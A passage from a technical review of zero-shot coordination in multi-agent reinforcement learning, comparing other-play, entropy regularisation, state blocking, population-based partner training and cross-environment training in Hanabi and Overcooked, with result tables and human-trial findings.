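They trained twelve agents by each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds. Two of the methods gave the agent the extra task of predicting whether each of its own cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown.

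| Training | Score with its training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points and barely lowered the self-play score. But card prediction alone, which changes neither the partner nor the labels, raised the cross-play score by 15 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that card prediction encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards instead of on private codes. Adding other-play to card prediction raised the cross-play score by a further 4.4 points.

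Shuffling the colours did not remove every private code. The least compatible of the agents trained with other-play alone used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". That code is arbitrary, but shuffling cannot disrupt it because it treats all colours alike. Agents with the simplest networks worked together almost perfectly. As the networks grew more complicated, different strategies emerged and compatibility fell.

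Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. On 20 decks, each played with both agents but by different people, the other-play agent scored higher on 15, tied on two and scored lower on three. The difference is large, although the sample is small. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents from other training runs that differed only in their seed, so scoring fairly well with those agents did not ensure that it could play well with people.

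The same researchers also tried to get rid of private codes by choosing the training partners. In one small staged programme, they trained an agent with a partner that acted at random, trained a second agent with the first, and so on for ten levels. The tenth-level agents scored 6.54 with copies of themselves and 2.05 with tenth-level agents from other runs, and the scores rose and fell from level to level. When each new agent trained with all its predecessors, the corresponding scores after five levels were 7.22 and 2.04. The lever game suggests why agents from different runs scored poorly together. With a random partner, a better lever earns 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09, so the first learner settles on one of the nine better levers and every later learner copies it. Nobody trained an agent with the same partners in a different order, so the experiment does not show whether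 the order mattered.

### When several policies tie

Hu and colleagues' argument for other-play assumes that the method has one optimal solution. Treutlein and colleagues showed that it can have several, and that players using different ones may not work well together. They formalised the setting as a *label-free coordination game*, in which each designer receives the same game with its labels shuffled, trains a team on it, and then sends one player to a match with the other designers' players.

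Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round the players earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. The levers are interchangeable, so in the first round the players can only choose at random, and they match half the time. After a match, both can repeat their lever or both can switch, and either plan guarantees a point in the second round. After a mismatch they choose at random again. Both plans average 0.5 points over the two rounds, and no policy has a higher other-play score.

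But if one player repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the average score drops to −0.5. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, other-play learned the two plans equally often. Half of all random pairings would then clash, so the average score between strangers is zero, no better than pulling levers at random. Relabelling the levers cannot remove this tie, because it doesn't change which plan is "repeat" and which is "switch". Treutlein and colleagues think such ties, and not just imperfect training, may account for the gap of more than eight points between other-play's self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi.

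Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method with a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains up to 32 policies with other-play and keeps the one that ranks highest on a scale that all the designers share. To compute a policy's rank, the designer first rewrites the record of each game so that it no longer depends on labels, for example by replacing each action with a number that shows when it first appeared. A neural network with fixed random weights then turns each record into a number, and the policy's rank is the average of these numbers over many games. Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is optimal in the label-free problem. In both of their test games, the method came close to the best possible cross-play scores.

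But they find their own solution unsatisfactory, because the random network is itself an arbitrary convention that the designers have to share in advance, and the goal was to avoid such conventions. Choosing the simpler plan instead would favour repeating over switching, but simplicity doesn't always help. In another of their games, one player has an extra task in the last round, and the best other-play policies use this irrelevant difference to decide which player should move after a mismatch. A sensible stranger would probably choose at random, but that policy scores lower, so other-play excludes it before any tie-breaking. Treutlein and colleagues propose letting designers agree on high-level ideas but not on code, parameters or random seeds. They concede that nobody has a precise test of what counts as a high-level idea.

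### Partners who reason alike

Other-play also depends on the partner's reasoning, because the 0.9 lever is the right choice only if the partner pulls it too. In the lever game, an other-play agent paired with a self-play agent never earns anything, whereas two self-play agents match one time in nine. The other-play agent would also earn nothing with a person who chooses a lever with the highest reward.

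There is fairly good evidence that separately built other-play agents are compatible. In the cooperative game Yokai, Wolski and colleagues found that other-play agents scored almost the same with partners from a different version of the method as with partners from their own. Teams that agree on other-play may therefore not need to agree on every technical detail. Partners trained by another method are a harder test. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* distinguishes cross-play between runs of one algorithm from cross-play between different algorithms, and classes other-play as a method designed for cross-play between runs.

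People often coordinate using the labels that other-play discards. Hu and colleagues mention the classic puzzle of two friends who lose each other in New York and have to guess where to meet. The friends can succeed because some places stand out to both of them, although nothing in the abstract game distinguishes one place from another.

When no option stands out, players need a way to agree on one during the game. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) test this in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, using a game in which two players have seven steps to converge on one of five cards before they choose, and must pick the same one. Other-play stops them from always picking green, but gives them no way to choose among five equivalent cards. Benintendi and colleagues therefore let each agent see which parts of the scene its partner's network attended to a moment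 earlier, and train it to look at the objects its partner will attend to next. This addition to other-play produced the best cross-play scores in the card game, a foraging game and a kitchen from OvercookedV2. It requires a partner that reveals its attention in the same format, which a stranger's agent may not do.

### Learning the symmetries

A designer can list the symmetries of Hanabi's colours, but finding all the symmetries of a large game automatically may take too much computation. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) instead learn useful relabellings from play. They also use a looser definition of symmetry. An expected return symmetry turns policies that are best in self-play into other policies that are equally good, even if it doesn't preserve the rules of the game. In one of their toy games, two ways of coordinating bring the same total reward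 by different routes. Exchanging them is an expected return symmetry but not an exact one, and agents that haven't trained together can fail to coordinate on which to use, just as they can with identical levers.

To find such relabellings, each designer first trains several ordinary self-play policies and freezes them. A second learner then searches for transformations that keep these policies' scores as high as possible. The designer keeps the best transformations and runs other-play with them. The frozen policies must sometimes try inferior actions, because otherwise a transformation could be arbitrary in situations that good players never reach.

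In two-player Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues compared groups of five agents. Plain self-play agents averaged 4.02 with one another, and other-play with all 120 reorderings of the colours raised the average to 8.61. Other-play with only 11 learned symmetries raised it to 21.64, while the self-play score stayed close to 24. The learned symmetries evidently covered conventions unrelated to exchanging colours.

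The result in OvercookedV2 is much weaker. The average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28, so the gap narrowed mostly because the agents became worse with their own partners. The method also fails to break the tie between repeating and switching in the two-lever game, since swapping actions or observations can't turn one plan into the other. Adding a third lever removes the problem. After a match, repeating is the only sure way to match again, because switching leaves two levers to choose from. After a mismatch, both players can choose the one lever that neither has pulled.

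### More randomness in ordinary self-play

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) have since beaten these methods in Hanabi by changing one training setting, the entropy bonus. Many learning algorithms include this small reward for spreading choices over several actions, to stop the agent from settling on a strategy too early. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, they made it unusually large. One of their examples is a game in which both players receive the payoff shown.

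| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent plays C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents trained together by ordinary self-play settle on A or on B and score 2 points, but agents trained separately lose 2 points if they have settled on different letters. While the partner still chooses at random, A scores only a third of a point on average and C scores 1. A large entropy bonus keeps the partner unpredictable for longer, so the agent learns to prefer C. After training, the designer makes the agent always take its most probable action, which removes the randomness.

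Forkel and colleagues proved, for an idealised form of training, that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, and that this policy respects all the symmetries of the game. The designer does not need to know the symmetries. Their Hanabi scores are listed below with those of Muglich and colleagues.

| Two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play (Muglich and colleagues) | 24.04 | 4.02 |
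| Other-play with known colour symmetries (Muglich and colleagues) | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-play with learned symmetries (Muglich and colleagues) | 23.74 | 21.64 |
| Self-play, small entropy bonus (Forkel and colleagues) | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Self-play, large entropy bonus (Forkel and colleagues) | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The two sets of experiments used different networks and settings, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, agents trained by plain self-play scored from 4 to more than 24 with partners they had not trained with, depending on the training setup. Before crediting an improvement to a new kind of training partner, researchers should check whether better settings for plain self-play would have achieved as much.

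High entropy also causes failures. In a guessing game, Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob with a light without losing points, give up points to show him the animal, or quit for 1 point. They gain 10 points if Bob names the animal correctly and lose 10 if he doesn't. When showing the animal meant giving up 3 points, high-entropy agents learned to show it, for a total of 7. When it meant giving up 8, they quit, although showing it would still have brought 2, because Bob still acted too randomly for Alice to rely on him to name an animal he could see. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the entropy bonus was so large that the agents no longer learned to play well. Language models also have trouble with the guessing game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose opposite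 codes for the light, each treating its own as the natural one. A shared written rule against arbitrary conventions led models to the safe option.

### Blocking parts of the game

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, change who the agent trains with, again without using known symmetries. They train a second policy that loses reward whenever it comes near certain randomly chosen situations, such as one square of a kitchen floor. This policy still has to finish the task, so it learns a detour that depends on which squares are blocked. The main agent plays the original game without penalties, half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners.

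The clearest result comes from a game in which four agents start at the centre of a small grid and must each reach a different one of four goals. The 24 ways to share out the goals are equally good. Plain self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other runs (cross-play). State blocking scored 982 and 957, while the next best method Kang and colleagues tested scored 236 in cross-play. State blocking had a smaller but consistent lead in four Overcooked kitchens. In Coordination Ring, it scored 316 in cross-play, compared with 175 for the runner-up, self-play across many different kitchens. It also did best with 40 human players. However, Kang and colleagues tuned state blocking separately for each environment and did not test other-play, so the results don't establish whether state blocking works better than other-play.

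The researchers also tested the method with parts removed, using the Overcooked kitchen where cross-play scores differed most. The full version scored 168. The score fell to 38 without the detour-taking partners and to 69 without the copies, so the agent needed both. Because the agent met both kinds of partner in a random mixture from the beginning, this is evidence about the kind of partner rather than the order in which partners are introduced.

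One part of the programme, the choice of which situations to block, changes during training. Early on, it samples these almost evenly from everything the agents have encountered. Later, it increasingly avoids blocking situations that are essential to the task, such as a cook being at the place where plates are picked up. Sampling evenly throughout training gave a lower score of 119. But Kang and colleagues did not test avoiding the essential situations from the start, so the improvement may come entirely from having more competent partners rather than from the gradual change.

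### When defecting pays

All of these methods help agents that want the same thing but fail to agree on how to get it. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the obstacle to cooperation is instead the incentive to defect. Suppose a designer adds other-play's relabelling to self-play and trains each agent on its own payoff. The relabelling can't swap cooperating and defecting, because that would change the payoffs. It can only swap the two players, which leaves the incentive to defect unchanged. Both agents therefore learn to defect, and they continue to defect with strangers.

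The designer could instead reward both agents with the sum of their payoffs. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation is then worth 6, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2, so both agents learn to cooperate. But this turns the dilemma into a common-interest game, and ordinary self-play would have found the same answer. The agents would also never meet a partner that gains by cheating them. Training on Hanabi has the same limitation, because no player profits from giving a false hint, so an agent doesn't learn when to distrust one.

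## Training with a population of unfamiliar partners

The next step after self-play and other-play is to widen the agent's exposure by training it with many partners that learned separately. Researchers call this population play or population-based training, although the second term originally referred to a method for evolving training settings. Most of this work uses Overcooked and other common-interest games, so the partners differ in habits and skill but share the same goal.

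### The two-stage procedure

The designer first trains a varied set of partners and freezes them. A new agent then trains with a partner drawn from the set in each game. If the frozen partners follow policies π₁ to π_K, the new agent looks for the policy π_A that maximises its average score with them:

(1/*K*) Σₖ *J*(π_A, πₖ).

Freezing the partners keeps them different from one another and leaves all the adapting to the new agent. When a whole population instead learns together in a common-interest game, its members adapt to each other and drift towards one way of playing.

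In the one-round lever game, a population of self-play partners did not help, because the agent had to choose before it could learn anything about its partner. In longer games, it has a chance to learn. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, two cooks block each other unless both go round the same way, but a partner's first steps may show which way it is going. An agent with memory can use those steps to adapt to both clockwise and anticlockwise partners. But it may instead learn a single routine that does tolerably well with every partner, and a good average training score isn't enough to tell which of the two it has learned.

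### Fictitious Co-Play

The best-known version of the procedure is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 Overcooked agents by self-play, changing only the random seed, and saved a checkpoint of each agent before training, when it earned about half its final reward, and at the end of training. They then trained a new agent with the resulting 96 checkpoints as partners.

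The seeds provide different conventions and the checkpoints different levels of skill. An agent that trains only with experts gets little practice with a partner who stands in the way or leaves a finished soup in the pot. Early checkpoints often do such things, and they require no extra training because every self-play run produces them anyway.

To test how much the checkpoints mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained some agents only with fully trained partners. They also varied the partners' neural networks. The scores are the average number of soups delivered per game across five kitchens.

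| Test partner | Standard version | Without checkpoints | With varied networks | Varied networks, no checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Held-out self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

The last two rows favor the standard version, because both sets of test partners include beginners much like the ones it trained with. The first row is a fairer test because the partner, a network trained to imitate recorded human games, was new to all of these agents. Training with checkpoints still more than doubled the score there. Varied networks helped only when there were no checkpoints.

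The human trial had 114 participants, recruited online. Each played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method and earned ten cents per soup delivered. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents from self-play, from population play without freezing, or from training with an imitator of human play. They also did better than teams whose agent had trained without checkpoints. Participants preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all the others, though the preference over the agent trained with the imitator was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047).

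The recordings suggest why beginners are useful training partners. People stood still for much of the game, which a self-play expert hardly ever does. People also used both cooking pots about equally, as did the Fictitious Co-Play agent. The other agents strongly favoured one pot and could end up waiting beside it while their human partner filled the other.

The procedure has two stages, but the new agent goes through only the second. It starts untrained and plays with beginners and experts in random order from the first game. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about the effect of the kind of partner, but it doesn't test the effect of order. No agent played with beginners first and experts later, and none trained in self-play before meeting the population, as it would in a staged programme.

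### Making the partners differ

Training partners from different random seeds does not reliably make them behave differently. In one later Overcooked experiment, nearly all the self-play partners specialised in fetching onions, so the Fictitious Co-Play agents that trained with them never had to fetch onions and did not learn to. These agents were almost useless when paired with a partner who tried to do the serving. Researchers have since tried several ways to deliberately make the training partners more varied.

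**Rewarding unusual actions.** Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, train all the partners at the same time, each with copies of itself, and add a bonus for variety across the group. The method, MEP for short, first averages the policies of the *n* partners in each situation *s*:

π̄(*a* | *s*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ πᵢ(*a* | *s*).

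The population entropy is the entropy of the partners' average policy π̄, −Σₐ π̄(*a* | *s*) log π̄(*a* | *s*), which is high when the group spreads its choices over many actions. In practice, each partner receives the game's reward *R* minus α log π̄(*a* | *s*), which gives a larger bonus for actions the group rarely takes. The constant α sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose two partners come to a fork. If both always go left, the population entropy is 0. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, it is log 2, or about 0.69. It is also 0.69 if both toss a coin, so the bonus rewards randomness as much as a real difference in habits. Zhao and colleagues want some of both, and they prove that the population entropy is never greater than the sum of the partners' average randomness and their average difference from one another. They maximise the population entropy rather than this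 sum because comparing every pair of partners takes longer and the differences can grow without limit, which may destabilise training.

MEP also changes how often the new agent meets each partner. It ranks the partners by their score with the agent, with the worst score ranked highest, and draws each partner with a probability proportional to the cube of its rank. With three partners the weights are 1, 8 and 27, so the agent plays 75% of its games with the hardest partner and under 3% with the easiest. As the agent improves with one partner, another takes the top rank. This is a kind of automatic staging, and the agents did worse without it. But the rule changes both when the agent meets each partner and how many games they play together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

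Zhao and colleagues also give a guarantee. If a person's probability of taking each action is always within a fraction ε of some partner's, the agent's score with that person is at least (1 − ε)^*T* times its worst score with any partner in the population, where *T* is the number of time steps. For a game of 400 steps and an ε of 1%, the factor is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.018. The guaranteed score is then less than 2% of the worst training score, so the evidence for MEP has to come from experiments.

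Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), using five partners and their checkpoints, beat Fictitious Co-Play with ten partners in all five Overcooked kitchens when the test partner was an imitator of human play. With people recruited online, MEP had the highest average score of the methods tested and did about as well as two people playing together. However, Strouse and colleagues had used 32 partners for Fictitious Co-Play, and scores still rose as the number of partners increased from 8 to 32, so the comparison probably understates what Fictitious Co-Play can do.

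**Looking for incompatible conventions.** Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, add partners one at a time. Each new partner learns to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the partners already in the set, roughly by maximising

*J*(π_new, π_new) − λ *J*(π_new, π_old),

where λ sets how much incompatibility counts. The obvious danger is sabotage. A partner can get a low score with strangers by noticing that something looks unfamiliar and then refusing to work, and an agent can learn nothing useful from a partner like that. The method, called CoMeDi, therefore includes "mixed play". Some games begin with a jumble of moves made with copies and with strangers, after which the partner earns reward for finishing the game well with its copy. It can no longer treat an odd-looking kitchen as a signal to stop cooking. In a study with 25 people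 playing Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues reported better than human-level scores.

A fixed set of partners leaves out behaviors that fall between those of its members. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) replace the set with a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a partner's policy. An adversary searches for numbers that produce partners with whom the agent has high regret, meaning that it scores much lower than a suitable teammate would. The generative model stays frozen, so the adversary can only choose among plausible cooperators, not create partners that sabotage the task. In a trial with 40 people, this method achieved the best results on Overcooked at the time.

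Regret is a better guide than a low score to which partners are useful for practice. An untrained partner gets a low score with anyone, so a rule that favors low-scoring partners, like MEP's, may keep choosing one long after the agent has nothing left to learn from it. Regret is the gap between the agent's score with a partner and the best score any teammate could get with that partner, so it falls as the agent approaches that best score.

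These methods all measure variety in actions or scores, so they can count two cooks as different when they do the same job by different routes. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) starts with written descriptions of behaviour instead. A language model writes many short descriptions of how somebody might play, such as an "onion-to-pot master", and selects the most realistic, relevant and specific. It then turns each selected description into a Python program that plays the game. A second model checks the program's play against the description, and a third suggests corrections, until the match is good enough or the attempts run out.

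Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with these scripted partners and tested them in four games with held-out partners that people had specified in advance. The table shows the average score with whichever held-out partner gave the lowest result. The games have different scales, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Training partners | Meeting at a landmark | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked |
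|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |
| MEP | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| Self-play agents without checkpoints | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |

The lead in hunting is clear, but PopGen and CoMeDi are tied in the landmark game. In Overcooked, the standard deviation over five runs was 44.6, larger than PopGen's average score, so some runs must have gone very badly. The agents' behavior in the kitchen is perhaps more informative than their scores. The PopGen agent divided its work almost equally among adding onions, starting the pot, collecting soup and serving it, and took on whichever job its partner left undone. Adding onions made up 68% of the CoMeDi agent's completed subtasks and none of the Fictitious Co-Play agent's.

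This result should be treated with caution because the held-out partners were scripted programs. PopGen's training partners were also scripted, while those of the other methods were not, so PopGen's agents may have had an advantage from the start. Teiletche and colleagues also did no human trial. On average, the scripts matched their descriptions in only about two-thirds of test games. Teiletche and colleagues also tried having the language model write a reward function and training a learner on it, but those partners matched their descriptions only 43% of the time, and agents trained with them scored lower in all four games.

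### When more variety made coordination worse

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues found that the most varied population of training partners did not produce the best agent. Their short paper appears in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). The researchers built Overcooked partners with quality diversity optimisation, which divides the space of possible behaviours into cells and searches for the best team in each. They defined 1,000 cells by how often a team picked up onions, picked up dishes and put ingredients in the pot. This should yield a range of partners, including cooks who only fetch onions and cooks who never touch them.

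They then trained a new agent with this population and other agents with four older kinds of population, and tested all the agents with the same unfamiliar partners. In one of the older populations, HSP, each partner received reward for a random mixture of subtasks. In another, TrajeDi, partners received reward for following different courses through the game. "Spread of subtasks" measures how much the partners differ in what they do, "spread of skill" is the variance of their scores, and "swap effect" is explained below.

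| Training population | Spread of subtasks | Spread of skill | Swap effect | Score with unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 8.61 | 14.32 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| MEP | 6.65 | 16.97 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 7.24 | 16.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 7.46 | 16.36 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Quality diversity | 10.34 | 4.77 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The quality diversity population had the widest spread of subtasks and produced the worst agent. Hedayatian and colleagues think this is because the agent did not learn to infer what kind of partner it had. To test this, they let each agent play half a game with one training partner and then swapped in another. The swap should lower the score of an agent that infers its partner's type, because its inference is now wrong, but should make little difference on average to an agent that plays the same way with everyone. The swap effect is the score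 without a swap minus the score with one.

Swapping partners slightly raised the score of the agent trained with the quality diversity population. This agent had apparently learned a fixed routine, the second of the two outcomes described earlier. That makes sense if the partners varied so much that the agent could not use what it saw early in a game to decide what to do next. The HSP partners may have been easier to predict because each had a steady preference for certain jobs. If this explanation is right, a useful population contains partners that call for different responses and that the agent can tell apart in time to respond.

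The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Ranking the five populations by swap effect gives a similar order to ranking them by test score, with a correlation of 0.7, but a random ordering of five items would do at least that well about one time in nine. Fictitious Co-Play is an exception, with the second-largest swap effect and the second-worst score. The HSP result may partly reflect the choice of test partners, which came from a method similar to HSP. A swap also changes the team, in addition to making the agent's expectations about its partner wrong. An extreme onion-fetcher followed by an extreme dish-carrier might get more done than either would alone.

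There is also a simpler explanation for the poor result. The quality diversity partners varied far less in skill than any of the others, and Strouse and colleagues found that removing the range of skill cut scores by more than half. All of these partners also began as the same trained agent, with only the last layer of its network changed, so they may have shared habits that the subtask counts missed. A fairer test would add beginners to the quality diversity population and train the agent again. The experiment still shows that a designer can increase a reasonable measure of variety and get a worse agent.

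### Varied partners or varied places

A designer can vary an agent's experience by changing the layout of the environment as well as the partner. Gessler and colleagues traced most failures with unfamiliar partners in the original Overcooked to unfamiliar situations, which a new layout can also produce.

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) studied both kinds of variety in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Agents trained on a continuing supply of program-generated levels did better on held-out levels in every game, though sometimes worse on the levels they knew. Larger populations were more diverse, but training with more diverse co-players helped in only some of the games. The researchers did not test the agents with people or measure the combined effect of the two kinds of variety.

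Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) asked in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* whether varied environments could replace varied partners. Their agents train only with copies of themselves, but in a different environment each time. In a small test game, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. With a fixed layout, self-play agents learn who goes up and who goes down, and agents from different training runs often clash. Fictitious Co-Play agents learn to respond to their partner's choice, but fail if the squares move. Agents trained on random layouts that excluded the fixed one scored 0.931 on it with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.955 for a perfect partner.

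Jha and colleagues wrote a generator for Overcooked that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and they trained every method for 3 billion steps. The cross-environment agents had never seen the five standard kitchens. When paired with agents from other runs of the same method, they still did better there than agents that had trained on those kitchens by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play. They also beat E3T, a leading method that makes the training partner partly random and teaches the agent to predict its actions. On 100 new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero.

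Training in new kitchens helps an agent work with new partners, though the reason is less obvious. An agent that always works in the same kitchen can memorise a sequence, such as walking to the third square and pressing a button, which fails as soon as a partner stands on that square. When the kitchen keeps changing, the agent has to learn the task itself, and probably some general habits, such as getting out of the way.

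In the human trial, 80 people played in two of the standard kitchens, 40 in each. The cross-environment agent scored higher with them than Fictitious Co-Play did, even though only Fictitious Co-Play had trained in those kitchens. E3T scored higher than both. Yet participants rated the cross-environment agent as more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable to work with than E3T, and it collided with them least. Jha and colleagues observed that it gave way to people even when this lowered the reward. Giving way makes an agent more pleasant to work with, but the score measures only how effectively it helps.

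One part of the study resembles staged exposure, though the stages vary the kitchen instead of the partners. After the varied training, some agents trained for another 100 million steps in a single kitchen. They became better with strangers in that kitchen but worse in new ones. A narrow final phase can evidently undo some of what a broad phase achieved, and the same might happen if training ended with one group of partners.

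#### Combining the two

Training with a single partner was not enough in every game. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a foraging task with two goals, where both agents must go to the same one. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents failed when the goals moved. Cross-environment agents handled the new positions but scored lower with new partners. A rule such as "take the upper goal" works in nearly any layout, so two copies of an agent can keep relying on it even when the goals move.

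Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the approaches. They trained six partners by self-play across many generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late checkpoints of each. They then trained a new agent with these partners, again across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's move. They report that Jha and colleagues had already tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens but got poor results with standard networks. Removing the prediction task also lowered the new method's scores.

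In the foraging task, when both the partners and the goal positions were new, cross-environment agents scored about half as much as agents trained with the combined method. In Overcooked, the combined method had the best average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens, none of which its agents had trained in, and in 100 new ones. Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people each play one game with each of six kinds of agent in one of two kitchens. The combined method scored significantly higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi, cross-environment training and a method that rewards agents for identifying their partners. Participants also found its agent the most adaptable and the least frustrating. The trial did not include a version without the prediction task, so it can't show how much of the gain over cross-environment training came from the added partners.

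The agent's internal activity supports the idea that good coordination involves inferring something about the partner. A simple classifier could identify from that activity alone whether the partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also adapted its behavior to the partner's skill. In one situation where it was holding an onion, it used the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, since that partner would likely bring the remaining onion. If the partner was a beginner, the agent walked to a pot that needed only one more onion, to ensure at least one soup.

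Zhang and colleagues also compared the diversity of the partner populations. Their measure takes the entropy of the average policy, as MEP does, but subtracts the average entropy of the partners' individual policies. Two partners that each choose left or right at random at a fork therefore score 0 instead of 0.69, while a pair in which one always goes left and the other always goes right still scores 0.69. By this measure, CoMeDi's partners were the most diverse, at 0.43, and the combined method's were the least, at 0.30. The better agent was again the one trained with the less diverse population, although here the varied kitchens and the prediction task could explain its better performance.

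### How many partners, and of what skill

Strouse and colleagues varied the number of self-play runs behind their population and tested the resulting agents with the imitator of human play.

| Self-play runs | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soups delivered | 8.4 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 |

The standard deviation across five training runs was between 0.3 and 0.6, so the differences beyond 32 are too small to be meaningful. Checkpoints made a much larger difference. Four runs with checkpoints scored 8.4, compared with 4.7 for 32 runs without them. For a designer with a limited budget, saving checkpoints is a better first step than adding more partners.

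Teiletche and colleagues found that far fewer partners were enough when the partners were different by design. They always trained with eight partners but varied how many were distinct, filling the remaining places with duplicates. This keeps the amount of training equal, which many comparisons of population size do not. In Overcooked, agents that had met only one or two distinct behaviours failed completely with at least one held-out partner. With three, the worst score rose sharply, and adding a fourth raised the average score by 34%. After four, both the variety of the descriptions and the scores levelled off. So the 32 self-play runs of Fictitious Co-Play may contain only a handful of distinct ways to cook, and a more complicated game would probably need more distinct partners.

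The safest choice is to train with a mixture of beginners, half-trained partners and experts. But when a beginner contributes nothing, the agent gets the most reward by doing the whole job alone, and too many such games could teach it to ignore help. None of these studies varied the proportion of beginners, so the designer would have to test a few mixtures and count how often the agent accepts a partner's help.

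A designer can find the point where more variety stops helping by enlarging the population in steps, say from four partners to eight to sixteen, while holding the total number of training games constant. After each step, several independently trained agents play with a set of validation partners, which should come from a different method than the training partners. The designer records the average score and the score with the worst partner, because an agent can have a good average and still fail completely with one kind of person. If neither score improves by more than the variation between training runs, the added partners are not worth including. The final test still needs a separate set of held-out partners.

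Measuring the population's variety helps to explain these scores but can't replace them. If variety has stopped rising, the new partners are duplicates and the designer needs another way to generate partners. If variety is still rising while the scores are flat or falling, the partner swap is worth trying. An agent whose score hardly changes after a swap is probably using one routine for everybody, and it may need more memory, a prediction task or partners whose habits are easier to recognise. If the agent adapts to its partners but fails when the kitchen changes, adding kitchens will probably help more than adding partners.

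## Training with partners whose interests conflict

Training with a varied population of cooks can teach an agent to work with strangers, but those cooks are all rewarded for delivering the soup. To learn whom to trust, an agent also needs partners that gain by cheating it. However, selfish agents that train together in such a game usually learn to defect.

### Why selfish learners settle on defection

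In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Two cooperators earn 1 point each per round, and two defectors earn nothing.

At the start of training, both agents act more or less at random, so each is as likely to cooperate after its partner defects as after its partner cooperates. Defecting saves a point every round and brings no retaliation, so both agents learn to defect. Neither can then gain by changing strategy alone. They would earn far more if both played tit for tat, and neither could gain by abandoning that strategy alone either, but ordinary learning rarely leads them to it.

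*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes two general obstacles. Repeated games usually have infinitely many stable outcomes, some of them very bad, and an agent that pursues its own reward is not particularly likely to reach a good one. The agent's task also keeps changing because its partner is learning too, but standard methods treat the partner as a fixed part of the environment.

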